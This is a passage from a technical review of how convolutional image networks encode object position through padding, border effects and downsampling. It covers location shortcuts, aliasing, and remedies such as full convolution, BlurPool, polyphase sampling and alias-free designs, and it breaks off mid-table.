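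The study attributes these losses to missing position information, but that is only one possible explanation. An object's class had nothing to do with its cell, so position could not have helped as evidence for the class. Removing the padding also means that filters cover the pixels near the border less often. To keep the maps from shrinking, the experimenters stretched each one back to its old size, which shifts its contents slightly. They note that this shift varies across the image, so a network could even use it to infer position. The experiment is good evidence that border effects reach the middle of the image, but weaker evidence that the unpadded network did worse because it lacked position information.

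A test on street scenes supports the same conclusion. Islam and colleagues trained DeepLabv3, a strong segmentation network, with different padding and scored it by the overlap between predicted and true regions. Over the whole image, it scored 74.0% with zero padding, 73.9% with reflection padding and 69.1% with no padding. In the outermost 5% of the image, the scores were 72.6%, 71.9% and 63.7%. Reflection padding made position much harder to read in the small VGG network, but DeepLabv3 performed almost as well with it as with zero padding. If reflection padding also makes position harder to read in DeepLabv3, then most of the drop from removing padding is due to something other than lost position information.

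### Blind spots

Border effects can also make a network miss an object. Alsallakh and colleagues began with a traffic light detector that gave a clearly visible light a high score in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was that the scene had shifted slightly up or down in the image.

To find the cause, they gave the detector an image made entirely of zeros and averaged the feature maps in each layer. The first layer's average was uniform because the zero padding matched the image. But each layer also adds constants to its outputs, so the second layer received nonzero values surrounded by zeros, and a frame one pixel wide appeared in its output. The frame thickened in later layers, and from about the eighth layer on, lines spread from it towards the middle of the map.

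Some of these lines raised the detector's score for "background" in a band near the top of the image. A traffic light in this band scored 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When the experimenters moved the whole scene up or down so that the light left the band, the detector found it with a high score. They then tested images with a single traffic light at each possible location, and the failures matched the band's position.

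Replacing the padding zeros with mirrored pixels, without retraining, made lights in the former blind spot detectable. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give. Retraining the detector with mirror padding also raised its overall average precision from 49.58% to 57%. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half.

The artefacts differed between the four sides, which Alsallakh and colleagues traced to the way downsampling uses the padding. For example, a row of four pixels with one zero added at each end has six places, numbered 0 to 5. A filter with three weights that moves two places at a time covers places 0, 1 and 2, then 2, 3 and 4, and never reaches the zero at place 5. In a row of five pixels, it takes one more step and covers the zeros at both ends.

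ResNet and MobileNet, a small network often used on phones, downsample like this five times. They use the padding evenly only if the input size is one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225. The standard size is 224, so in every downsampling layer the filters cover zeros at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. As a result, several of the trained filters were lopsided on average. Training with 225 by 225 inputs, with no extra image content, made the filters more symmetric and raised the accuracy of five networks by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

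Uneven padding could be part of the reason why earlier studies found position information in networks, as Alsallakh and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the whole reason. VGG16 downsamples with unpadded 2 by 2 pooling, so by their formula a 224 by 224 input causes no unevenness. Position could still be read from VGG16 at that size, with a score of 0.742. Uneven padding may help explain why ResNet-152 scored higher, but no one seems to have tested this.

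### What the network does with the information

Even when position is available, a network may not use it. Murase and colleagues studied this in medical images, where position should be especially useful because organs lie in much the same place in every picture. They trained U-Net, a standard segmentation network, to outline lungs and hearts in X-rays and parts of the heart in MRI scans. Some versions used zero padding and others reflection padding, with or without two extra input channels that gave each pixel's coordinates.

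On clean images, neither the padding nor the coordinates made much difference. For the X-rays, the score for overlap with the true outlines was 0.967 without coordinates and between 0.960 and 0.965 with them. When the experimenters added noise to the test X-rays, the network with reflection padding did worse than the one with zero padding, and giving it coordinates closed the gap. This suggests that U-Net got some position information from the zeros, but that this information mattered mainly when the image was hard to read.

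A much smaller network, with only four convolutional layers, also used zero padding but apparently got little useful position information from it. It scored only slightly above 0.5 on clean X-rays, compared with about 0.9 when it received coordinates. Predicting the average outline for every patient scores 0.81. With so few layers, the influence of the border may not have reached far enough into the image.

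In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) examined three networks trained on ImageNet and found individual filters that detect the image border. A filter that detects ordinary edges will also respond to the line made by zero padding, so they looked for filters whose responses at the border stood out even from their most extreme responses elsewhere. About 2% of the filters met this condition, including 81 in ResNet-50. Most of these responded to only one side of the image, and the bottom was the most common side in all three networks. The examples they inspected stopped detecting the border when they replaced zero padding with reflection padding.

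They then switched only those 81 filters in ResNet-50 to reflection padding and ran the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The total probability assigned to "drum" fell by 9%, and the total for "cheetah" rose by 10%. Switching the same number of randomly chosen filters had little effect on most classes. So the border detectors raise the probability of some classes and lower that of others.

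However, they rarely changed the final answer. The predicted class differed in only 67 of the 5,000 images whose outputs changed most. But the test probably understates how much the network uses position. The other 98% of filters kept their zero padding, so the network could still get information about the border from them. The validation photographs were also framed like the training photographs, which made this an i.i.d. test, and such a test can't reveal a location shortcut.

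## Does global pooling remove position?

Global pooling discards the layout of each feature map, but the pooled values can still depend on the object's location because the image border affects the responses before pooling. Kayhan and van Gemert used coloured blocks to test whether networks with global pooling use location to classify images.

Each image in the Red-Green dataset is a black square of 32 by 32 pixels with one red and one green block, both 4 by 4 pixels. Red is to the left of green in class 1 and to the right in class 2, so the correct answer depends only on the blocks' relative position. In the 2,000 training images, however, the blocks were always near the top in class 1 and near the bottom in class 2. One test set had the same arrangement, and the other was a copy with the heights swapped.

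Every network had four convolutional layers, three of which halved the size of the map, followed by global max pooling. The networks differed only in how they treated the border. Their average accuracies over ten runs were:

| Convolution | Padding | Matching test | Swapped test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid | None | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same | Zero | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same | Circular | 73.7% | 73.7% |
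| Full | Zero | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The network with "valid" convolution scored almost exactly what a rule based only on height would, so it made very little use of the order of the colours. The network with "same" convolution and zero padding relied on height nearly as much, although it classified about one in twelve of the swapped images correctly.

With full convolution, the network was right 89.7% of the time whether or not the heights were swapped. It had to use the order of the colours. Circular padding also made height irrelevant, but accuracy was lower. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute this to the content that circular padding brings in from the opposite side of the image. That content is probably especially harmful in this task, because joining the left edge to the right edge turns each row into a ring of 32 pixels. If green is 10 pixels to the right of red on this ring, then red is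 also 22 pixels to the right of green, so only the sizes of the gaps distinguish the two classes.

Judged by the matching test alone, valid convolution would be the best choice, although it fails on almost every swapped image.

The network without padding relied most on position, even though zero padding is the usual explanation for position information. This may be because valid convolution covers pixels near the edge even less often than same convolution does, and the difference grows with every layer. With 3 by 3 filters, for example, these four layers would shrink the image to a 2 by 2 map, and the bottom seven rows of pixels would not affect any of its values. Moving a block up or down could then greatly change the responses that reach the pooling.

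In the read-out experiments on VGG, removing the padding made position harder to read, but those experiments required reconstructing a smooth map of positions across the whole image. A Red-Green network only needs to distinguish the top from the bottom, and its training rewards it for doing so. A network with a low read-out score may therefore still use a location shortcut.

### Full convolution as a remedy

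Full convolution removed the shortcut in the Red-Green test, but it enlarged the feature maps and slowed training. Kayhan and van Gemert also tested full convolution on ordinary photographs. They trained four sizes of ResNet on 200 ImageNet classes and shifted the test images diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised the average accuracy of ResNet-34 from 82.1% to 85.7%, and the network gave the same answer for two random shifts of an image 90.1% of the time, up from 87.6%. The largest network, ResNet-101, gained the least accuracy, at 0.8 points.

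The benefit was greater when training data were scarce. With 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 reached 31.1% accuracy with full convolution and 26.4% with same convolution, but the two did about equally well when trained on all the images. Full convolution also helped on two small video datasets. On one, UCF101, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-34 adapted to video from 37.0% to 46.9%.

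These results fit the idea that networks trained on few examples pick up accidental links between position and class. However, none of the experiments swapped the classes' positions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing a location shortcut. Full convolution also gives pixels near the edge the same filter coverage as the rest, which could help by itself.

Biscione and Bowers tested larger movements. They trained networks to recognise objects 50 pixels wide at the left edge of a 224 by 224 pixel black image, then tested them on the same objects all over the image. Full convolution improved VGG16 with batch normalisation (which rescales each layer's responses) only slightly, and only on some datasets. But VGG16 has fully connected layers after its convolutional ones, with separate weights for each place in the last feature map. Full convolution changes the padding but keeps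 these separate weights, so this result is weak evidence about its effect in a network with global pooling.

### How pooled numbers can identify a place

Position can survive global pooling because different channels can respond to objects in different places. In the earlier example of a row of 100 pixels, a channel that shifts its input right through 50 layers has a pooled value of 1 only if the bright pixel started in the left half, and one that shifts its input left has a pooled value of 1 only if the pixel started in the right half. The two pooled values therefore show which half the pixel started in.

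The same method can identify a small region in two dimensions. Let F(u, v) be the pooled value of a channel whose shifts keep a bright pixel in the map only if it started in column u or lower and row v or lower. Then

F(u₂, v₂) − F(u₁, v₂) − F(u₂, v₁) + F(u₁, v₁)

is 1 if the pixel started in columns u₁ + 1 to u₂ and rows v₁ + 1 to v₂, and 0 otherwise. With suitable channels, a final layer that only adds and subtracts pooled values can therefore identify any cell of a grid. Global average pooling allows this too, because it only makes the values smaller.

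This construction shows that position information can survive pooling, but not that a trained network would learn to preserve it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether one would in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, using photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They put each photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained GAPNet, a version of ResNet-18, to identify the cell. Its last convolutional layer has one channel per cell, and the global average of each channel is that cell's score. GAPNet has no layer after the pooling that could recover the position.

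GAPNet identified the correct cell every time on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells, whether it used zero, reflection or replication padding. A network can therefore learn this without a border of zeros. Reflection and replication padding still affect responses near the edge differently from those in the middle.

Islam and colleagues then built PermuteNet, which shuffles the pooled values at random before a final linear layer reads them. They trained both designs to identify the cell and, separately, to recognise the object. The results with zero padding were:

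| | 3 by 3 grid | 5 by 5 grid | 7 by 7 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell, guessing | 11.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Cell, GAPNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cell, PermuteNet | 78.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Object, guessing | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Object, GAPNet | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Object, PermuteNet | 73.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

They conclude that networks encode position in the order of the channels, whereas information about the object's class depends little on that order. GAPNet's perfect scores are strong evidence that position can survive global average pooling, but the evidence for the conclusion about order is weaker.

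Channels have no meaningful order. If you reorder them and reorder the next layer's weights to match, the network computes the same function. A fixed shuffle would therefore change nothing, because training could adapt the weights to it. A shuffle that keeps changing removes the linear layer's information about which channel each value came from.

But shuffling does not change the total of the pooled values, S. A linear layer can give class k the score kS − k²/2 by using the weight k for every channel and a bias of −k²/2. The class whose number is closest to S then gets the highest score. If the earlier layers learn to produce a total near 1 for the first cell, near 2 for the second and so on, the network can identify the cell despite the shuffle.

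This would explain why PermuteNet's accuracy was about seven to ten times the guessing rate. It also suggests a simpler reason for the decline on larger grids, which is that 49 cells are harder to tell apart by a single total than 9. The object task had ten classes on every grid, so the fairest comparison is the 3 by 3 grid, where the cell task had nine. There, PermuteNet was more accurate on cells than on objects, although it fell further below GAPNet on cells. Training also differed, with 20 passes through the data for cells and 100 for objects.

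GAPNet was trained to identify position. Islam and colleagues also tested whether position information remains after pooling in networks trained for other tasks. They froze two versions of ResNet-18, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs and the other to do semantic segmentation. They added a 1 by 1 convolution followed by global average pooling, and trained only the added convolution to identify the cell containing the photograph. A 1 by 1 convolution applies the same weighted sum at every place, so averaging before or after it gives the same result, which makes this in effect a linear probe of the pooled features.

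The probe could decode the location from both networks, and shuffling the channels made it much less accurate. An ordinary image classifier can therefore retain position information after global average pooling, even without being trained to predict position. But the photographs were on unusual black backgrounds, and the probe tested only whether location could be decoded, not whether the classifier used it. The same researchers found some evidence that networks use position in other tasks, since switching off position-sensitive channels harmed segmentation more than switching off random ones.

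### Recognising objects in new places

Other experiments seem to support the standard argument that global pooling removes position. In *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16 to sort 24 unfamiliar three-dimensional objects into two arbitrary categories. Each object was 40 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. They trained the network until it classified every object correctly in its training position, then moved the objects by up to 160 pixels.

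Without pretraining, the standard VGG16 could not recognise the objects much beyond the places where it had learned them. Random shifts of up to 20 pixels during training helped only around those places. After pretraining on ImageNet, its accuracy fell from about 100% to about 85% as the objects moved further away. With global average pooling, accuracy stayed at 100%, with or without pretraining. Tests over the whole image, averaged over 20 runs, gave the same result, which Blything and colleagues call complete translation invariance.

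*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) makes the same point with a smaller experiment. A network with two convolutional layers and global max pooling learns to distinguish a plus sign from a circle when both appear near the centre of an image. It then classifies both perfectly in the corners, which the textbook attributes to the pooling.

These results are compatible with the Red-Green test because the two sets of training data differed in whether position predicted the label. In the Blything experiment, objects from both categories appeared in the same place, so a channel that distinguished left from right could not help the network reduce its loss. In the Red-Green data, height alone gave the right answer on every training image, so the network could reduce its loss by using a channel that distinguished top from bottom.

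A network's output can also change with position even when its accuracy in new places is perfect. In the table of made-up networks, the score s × (2 + q) changes with position but always has the correct sign. A network with that score would pass Blything's test, yet a probe could still recover the object's quarter from its features. The test shows that a network can apply what it learned in one place to others when position is uninformative. Showing that VGG16 with global average pooling resists a position cue would require training it with one category on the left and the other on the right, then testing it with the sides swapped.

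Biscione and Bowers ran a similar experiment with the standard VGG16. They divided the image into nine areas and trained the network on 18 classes of handwritten letters, showing only two classes in each area. When they later showed every letter in every area, the network recognised letters only in the areas where it had learned them. It had seen letters all over the image during training, but a letter's position had always narrowed the answer to two classes. This version of VGG16 has fully connected layers instead of global pooling, so the result only shows what can happen without global pooling.

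Global pooling doesn't guarantee that a network will recognize objects in new places, even when position is uninformative. Biscione and Bowers found that VGG16 with global average pooling scored about 98% across the image after learning objects in a single place. ResNet-50 did poorly without pretraining, although it has global average pooling by default. DenseNet-121, which also ends in global average pooling, reached high accuracy on most of the datasets. Biscione and Bowers suggest this may be because each of its layers can use information from the input and all earlier layers.

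ResNet-50's failures formed a checkerboard across the image, which Biscione and Bowers take as a hint that downsampling is responsible. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) also reports repeating patterns in VGG-type networks, even though global average pooling made these networks much less sensitive to shifts overall. Border effects alone would not produce a regular checkerboard, so downsampling appears to be a second way for position to affect the pooled values.

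### Does convolution prevent the shortcut by design?

The most direct evidence for the claim that global pooling removes position by design comes from a small convolutional network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on the stars and moons. The network had global average pooling and correctly classified every image in which the shapes were scattered. No one appears to have published an independent rerun that uses a deeper convolutional network, or one that swaps the positions of the stars and moons instead of scattering them.

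The original result may have little to do with resistance to location, because the network could have used the objects' size as a shortcut instead. The number of white pixels also separates the stars from the moons, and if a channel copies the image, its global average is proportional to that number. Global average pooling therefore makes size very easy to use, and scattering the objects doesn't change their size.

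The Red-Green data have no such easy alternative, because both classes contain the same amounts of red and green. The position cue is also simpler, because a network needs only the height of the blocks. In the stars and moons problem, it must combine height with left-right position, which a network with three convolutional layers may not have been able to do far from the border. For example, three layers of 3 by 3 filters without downsampling have a receptive field only 7 pixels wide.

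*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) tests a deep network more directly. It uses generated images of handwritten digits with six properties that can be varied independently: position, hue, lightness, size, texture and shape (which digit it is). One property was the label. In the strictest study, a second property was perfectly correlated with the label during training, and the other four varied at random. For example, when shape was the label and position was the second property, each of three digits appeared in only one region of the image during training. The test images then put each digit in other regions.

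The main network was an unpretrained ResNet-18, which has global average pooling. It used position as a shortcut for all five other properties, including shape. When it took a shortcut, its accuracy on the mismatched images could fall close to zero, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This is position reliance in the strict sense, because the network bases its answer on the region and gives the wrong digit.

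Eulig and colleagues also reversed the roles and made position the label. The network again relied on position rather than shape, although both were perfectly predictive. This contradicts the expectation that convolution makes position one of the less available cues, at least for a deep network that only has to distinguish three separate regions. They caution that they chose the regions, colours and other values arbitrarily, so the ranking of the properties applies only to this dataset.

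They also varied how strictly position and shape went together. In one version, each digit appeared in two of the three regions during training. The network still made shortcut errors when a digit appeared in the third, perhaps because it could use each region to rule out one digit during training. In another version, a small share of the training images broke the usual pairing, so every combination appeared. When this share was 10% or more, the network no longer took shortcuts for any property except texture.

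The second result may help explain why position was such a weak cue in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues. Each digit was outside its usual cell in 30% of their training images, so a rule based on position would often have been wrong. The two experiments also used different networks and different numbers of competing cues, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Most of the other networks behaved like ResNet-18. The exception was a ResNet-50 with frozen ImageNet features, which used position as a shortcut less often. Its convolutional layers could not adapt to the new data, so it could use only the position information already present in its ImageNet features.

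Convolutional architecture does not always prevent a network from using the location shortcut. ResNet-18 has both convolution and global pooling, the two features that the standard argument relies on, but it still used the location shortcut when position correlated perfectly with the digit. It is reasonable to say that location is harder for a convolutional network to use than for a fully connected one, but this doesn't mean that the convolutional network will rely on shape instead.

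Global pooling is guaranteed to remove position only if the pooled values stay the same wherever the object is, and full convolution alone does not ensure this in a network that downsamples. The Red-Green networks halve the resolution three times, so shifting the image by 8 pixels shifts the last feature map by exactly one place. The swap moved the blocks by about 16 pixels on average. If it moved every pair by exactly 16 pixels, the blocks stayed aligned with the downsampling, and the identical scores are not evidence of what happens after a shift of 3 or 5 pixels.

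## Does pooling inside the network protect against small shifts?

Global pooling happens once, near the end of a network. Most convolutional networks also shrink their feature maps in earlier layers, either with local pooling or with filters that skip positions. Local max pooling removes the effect of some small shifts, because the maximum in a window often stays the same.

With some patterns, however, a shift by one pixel can change every second value. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives the example

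0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.

The maximum values of the pairs are 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts one place to the left and the first 0 moves to the right end, the row becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, and the maximum values are 1, 1, 1, 1. Global average pooling would then return 0.5 for the original row and 1 for the shifted one, although the pattern is the same.

### Aliasing

Zhang splits max pooling into two operations. The first takes the maximum of every pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 (treating the row as a ring). This operation is equivariant. The second keeps every other value, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1 depending on where it starts. The problem therefore comes entirely from this downsampling. A convolution that moves two places at a time has the same problem.

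The simplest case is a pattern that alternates between +1 and −1. Its average is zero, but if you keep every second value, you get either all +1 or all −1. Fine detail has become a change in overall level, and a one-pixel shift reverses the direction of that change. This distortion, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards, because the camera takes too few frames per turn.

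According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal completely only if each cycle of its shortest ripple contains more than two of them. If a layer keeps every second value, those values therefore determine the original map only if all its ripples are longer than four places. In the example, the row of overlapping maxima contains the alternating pattern, which repeats every two places, at a strength of a quarter. Keeping every second value adds that quarter to the row's average or subtracts it, so the average changes from 0.75 to 1 or 0.5.

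Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show what follows for global pooling. If a feature map r meets the condition of the theorem, its value at any place x can be computed from the values kept at the places xᵢ:

r(x) = Σ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ), summed over i,

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Adding up both sides over all x shows that the total of the kept values is a constant multiple of the total of the whole map. Shifting the image doesn't change the total of the whole map (ignoring the border), so it doesn't change the total of the kept values either, and global average pooling gives the same result.

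Without that condition, a network is guaranteed to be exactly invariant only to certain shifts. If its layers together reduce the resolution by a factor of s, shifting the image by s pixels moves the last feature map by exactly one place. Other shifts change which values the network keeps. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical shifts must both be multiples of s, which is true of one shift in s². For s = 32, the usual factor in a ResNet, that is 1 in 1,024. Azulay and Weiss put the factor for InceptionResNetV2 at 60, or 1 shift in 3,600.

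Zhang confirmed this pattern in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The features moved exactly with the image until the first downsampling. After that, they did so only when the image shifted by a multiple of two pixels, and this multiple doubled with each further downsampling.

### How often does one pixel change the answer?

A lack of guaranteed invariance would matter little if the outputs hardly changed in practice. Azulay and Weiss measured the changes with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six pretrained networks, three from each of two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch. They used four ways of altering an image by one pixel:

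- They cut a random square out of the photograph, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph so that its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the background with colours that continued the photograph.
- They left the shrunken photograph in place and changed its size by one pixel.

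People can hardly see any of these changes. The networks nevertheless changed their predicted class in up to about 30% of cases. The published figures for two of the tests are:

| Network | Moved crop | Moved photograph on black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

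These failure rates are for a fixed shift, with no search for the most damaging one. Not all of the failures were near-ties between two classes. For the Keras ResNet-50 on a black background, the probability of the class it originally chose changed by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

The crop test adds a little new content at one edge, so part of its effect could come from that content instead of the shift. The black background avoids this problem, but small photographs surrounded by black are unlike most training images, and the networks were much less stable on unfamiliar images. The 30% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a small shift would change a network's output on an ordinary photograph.

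Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the features of intermediate layers to see where the instability arises. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. In the last layers of the two more modern networks they examined, some feature maps responded to an object but stopped responding after a small shift. A filter that responds only when a part of the object is exactly in the middle of its receptive field would behave this way. If the layer keeps only every second position, the filter can detect the part at even positions and miss it at odd ones.

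### Blurring before downsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before downsampling it, which removes the detail that the coarser grid can't represent. Early networks did something similar with average pooling, but max pooling replaced it because it gave better accuracy. Zhang's method, BlurPool, combines max pooling with blurring. It takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result with a small fixed filter, and then keeps every second value.

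Blurring the overlapping maxima 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value now gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two rows still differ, but both average 0.75 because these weights cancel the alternating pattern exactly.

Zhang replaces a stride-2 convolution with one computed at every position, then applies the ReLU, blurs and downsamples. This takes extra computation, so he left the first stride-2 convolution in ResNet, where the feature maps are largest, unchanged. In the VGG network for CIFAR-10, the widest blur filter added 12.3% to the running time.

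Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same class to two randomly shifted versions of an image. On ImageNet, a five-weight blur raised consistency from 89.2% to 91.3% for ResNet-50 and from 78.2% to 82.5% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's accuracy also rose from 76.2% to 77.0%, which was surprising because blurring removes information. In a VGG network trained without shifted images, a seven-weight blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%.

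Training doesn't produce this solution by itself. When Zhang let training adjust the five blurring weights, accuracy held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The loss measures how well the network classifies the training images, and a network can classify them correctly without being invariant to shifts in general.

The ImageNet gain was modest, since ResNet-50 still classified two shifted copies of the same image differently in 8.7% of cases. Azulay and Weiss also tested blurred networks. A one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for photographs shown at an unusual size on a black background, and up to 20% of the time for the least typical crops.

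They attribute this to the nonlinear steps that follow the blurring. For example, two rows might each contain a single 1, at place 4 in the first and place 3 in the second. After a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for the first row and 1, 6, 1, 0 for the second. Both still add up to 8. But if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps a nonzero value. The totals now differ, so global average pooling gives different outputs. Even a perfect blur doesn't prevent this, because the individual samples still differ between the rows and the ReLU cuts them off differently.

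### Letting the image choose the grid

Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, leave the detail in the map and change which values the network keeps when it downsamples. A layer that halves the resolution in one dimension can keep the values at either the even or the odd positions. These two sets of values are the map's polyphase components, and in two dimensions there are four. A one-pixel shift reorders the components and may also shift the values within them. Ordinary downsampling always keeps the component at the same place in the order, so it keeps different values after the shift.

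Adaptive polyphase sampling works as follows:

1. It splits the feature maps into the four candidates, using the same split for all channels.
2. It adds up the squares of the values in each candidate.
3. It keeps the candidate with the largest total.

In the max-pooling example, the candidates are 0, 1, 0, 1 (total 2) and 1, 1, 1, 1 (total 4). The layer keeps the second one whether or not the image has shifted, so the values are exactly the same and a ReLU cuts them off in the same way. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) notes that the layer isn't equivariant in the usual sense, because how far its output moves depends on which candidate it keeps. But the output is always a shifted copy, which is enough for global pooling.

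Chaman and Dokmanić tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet with shifts of up to 32 pixels. Their method raised consistency from 80.4% to 100%, while the best blurred version reached 87.9%. It also raised accuracy on unshifted images from 64.9% to 67.1%. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, consistency was perfect even before training, which shows that it came from the architecture. The method was slower, taking 11.9 milliseconds per image instead of 8.2.

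Perfect consistency doesn't by itself make a network useful, though. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) points out that a network that always outputs zero is also perfectly consistent. The paper proposes a version in which the network learns how to choose the candidate.

This method still produces aliasing because it doesn't remove the fine detail. The distortion is the same at every whole-pixel shift, but a moving camera rarely shifts the scene by a whole number of pixels. A half-pixel shift creates new values between the old ones, so the candidates change.

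### Removing aliasing completely

To handle these fractional shifts, *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) redesigns every layer that causes aliasing in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. It treats a feature map as samples of a continuous image and requires each layer to act on that image the same way wherever the samples fall.

Michaeli and colleagues downsample with an ideal blur, which takes a Fourier transform of the feature map, removes the frequencies too high for the new grid, and transforms the rest back. The nonlinear step is harder because a ReLU puts sharp corners into the signal, and corners contain arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can represent. ConvNeXt's own activation, a smooth relative of the ReLU, also creates such frequencies, so they replaced it with a polynomial, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², whose coefficients the network learns.

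Squaring only doubles the highest frequency, since cos²(ωx) = ½ + ½ cos(2ωx). If the original grid can carry frequencies up to B, squaring can produce frequencies up to 2B. Suppose the layer moves the map to a grid 1.5 times as fine before squaring. This grid can carry frequencies up to 1.5B, so those between 1.5B and 2B show up as false ripples between B and 1.5B. The layer then removes everything above B, including the false ripples, and returns to the original grid.

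They also changed ConvNeXt's normalisation, which had rescaled each pixel separately, so that it rescales a whole layer by one number. The results on ImageNet were:

| Network | Accuracy | Same answer after whole-pixel shift | Same answer after half-pixel shift | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| With polyphase sampling | 82.1% | 99.998% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
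| Alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 418 hours |

The modified network gave the same answer after a half-pixel shift 97.0% of the time, and moving the activations to a finer grid raised this to 100%. The improvement supports Azulay and Weiss's explanation that blurring falls short because of the nonlinear steps.

The alias-free network is slightly less accurate on unshifted images but more accurate when an adversary chooses the shift. ConvNeXt classified 73.7% of images correctly at every whole-pixel and half-pixel shift on a grid of up to 31.5 pixels, compared with 79.7% for the polyphase version and 81.0% for the alias-free network. However, the alias-free network took five times as long to train and 9.16 milliseconds to classify an image instead of 1.39. Michaeli and colleagues think more efficient code could close much of that gap.

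You can also avoid aliasing by not downsampling at all. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly stable in their shift tests. Its accuracy was about 80%, about the same as that of a similar network that downsamples. But Zhang estimates that a large network without downsampling would take 4 times the computation in the second block of layers and 256 times in the fifth.

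### What happens when the image doesn't wrap around?

The perfect scores for polyphase sampling and the alias-free network come from circular shifts, in which the pixels that leave on one side return on the other. The networks also used circular padding, so they had no border. The researchers chose this setup to separate the effects of downsampling from those of the border. When a real camera turns, however, part of the scene leaves the picture and something new enters.

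Chaman and Dokmanić repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with ordinary zero padding and shifted crops. Polyphase sampling raised the consistency of ResNet-18 from 90.8% to 95.1%, and adding a five-weight blur raised it to 96.3%. Blurring alone gave 95.1%. Even with circular padding and circular shifts, consistency fell to 98.1% when the images were 30 pixels wide, because halving 30 gives 15, and an odd number of positions can't be split evenly into two candidates.

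Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested the alias-free network on realistic shifts by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. After a random one-pixel shift, the alias-free network gave the same class 99.1% of the time, compared with 96.1% for the smallest standard ConvNeXt. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the class changed for 2.7% of images with the alias-free network and 10.2% with ConvNeXt.

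The features were less stable than the predicted class. Shifman and Weiss used each image's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. A one-pixel shift could change the match for about one image in ten with the alias-free network and about four in ten with ConvNeXt.

No architecture could guarantee invariance to every realistic shift, because a shift can push the object out of the picture. Shifman and Weiss propose a method that gives a partial guarantee. It scores every possible smaller crop of the image by a fixed rule and gives only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the image moves slightly, the same crop usually still scores highest. They calculate that, with an idealised scoring rule, no one-pixel shift would change the output for at least 91% of images. The method needs no retraining, but it reduced the accuracy of the small ConvNeXt from 78.3%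 to about 73%.

### Two causes and two kinds of repair

The border and the downsampling are separate causes of shift sensitivity, so fixing one should leave the other in place. In their diagonal-shift experiment on ImageNet, Kayhan and van Gemert also compared full convolution, which addresses the border, with BlurPool, which addresses aliasing. The consistency scores were:

| Network | Neither | Full convolution | BlurPool | Both |
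| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 86.43% | 88.38% | 88.32% | 90.03% |
| ResNet-34 | 87.62% | 90.12% | 89.21% | 91.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 90.21% | 91.36% | 91.68% | 92.75% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.76% | 91.71% | 92.36% | 92.86% |

In ResNet-18, full convolution alone added 1.95 points and BlurPool alone added 1.89. Together they added 3.60, just under the sum of 3.84. The gains nearly add up in the other networks too, as you would expect if the two methods fix different problems. Even with both, ResNet-18 gave different answers to two shifted versions of the same image about 10% of the time.

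The methods also differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | Border effects | Aliasing | Shifts with a guaranteed identical output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full convolution | Keeps responses from leaving the map | Unchanged | At best, multiples of s |
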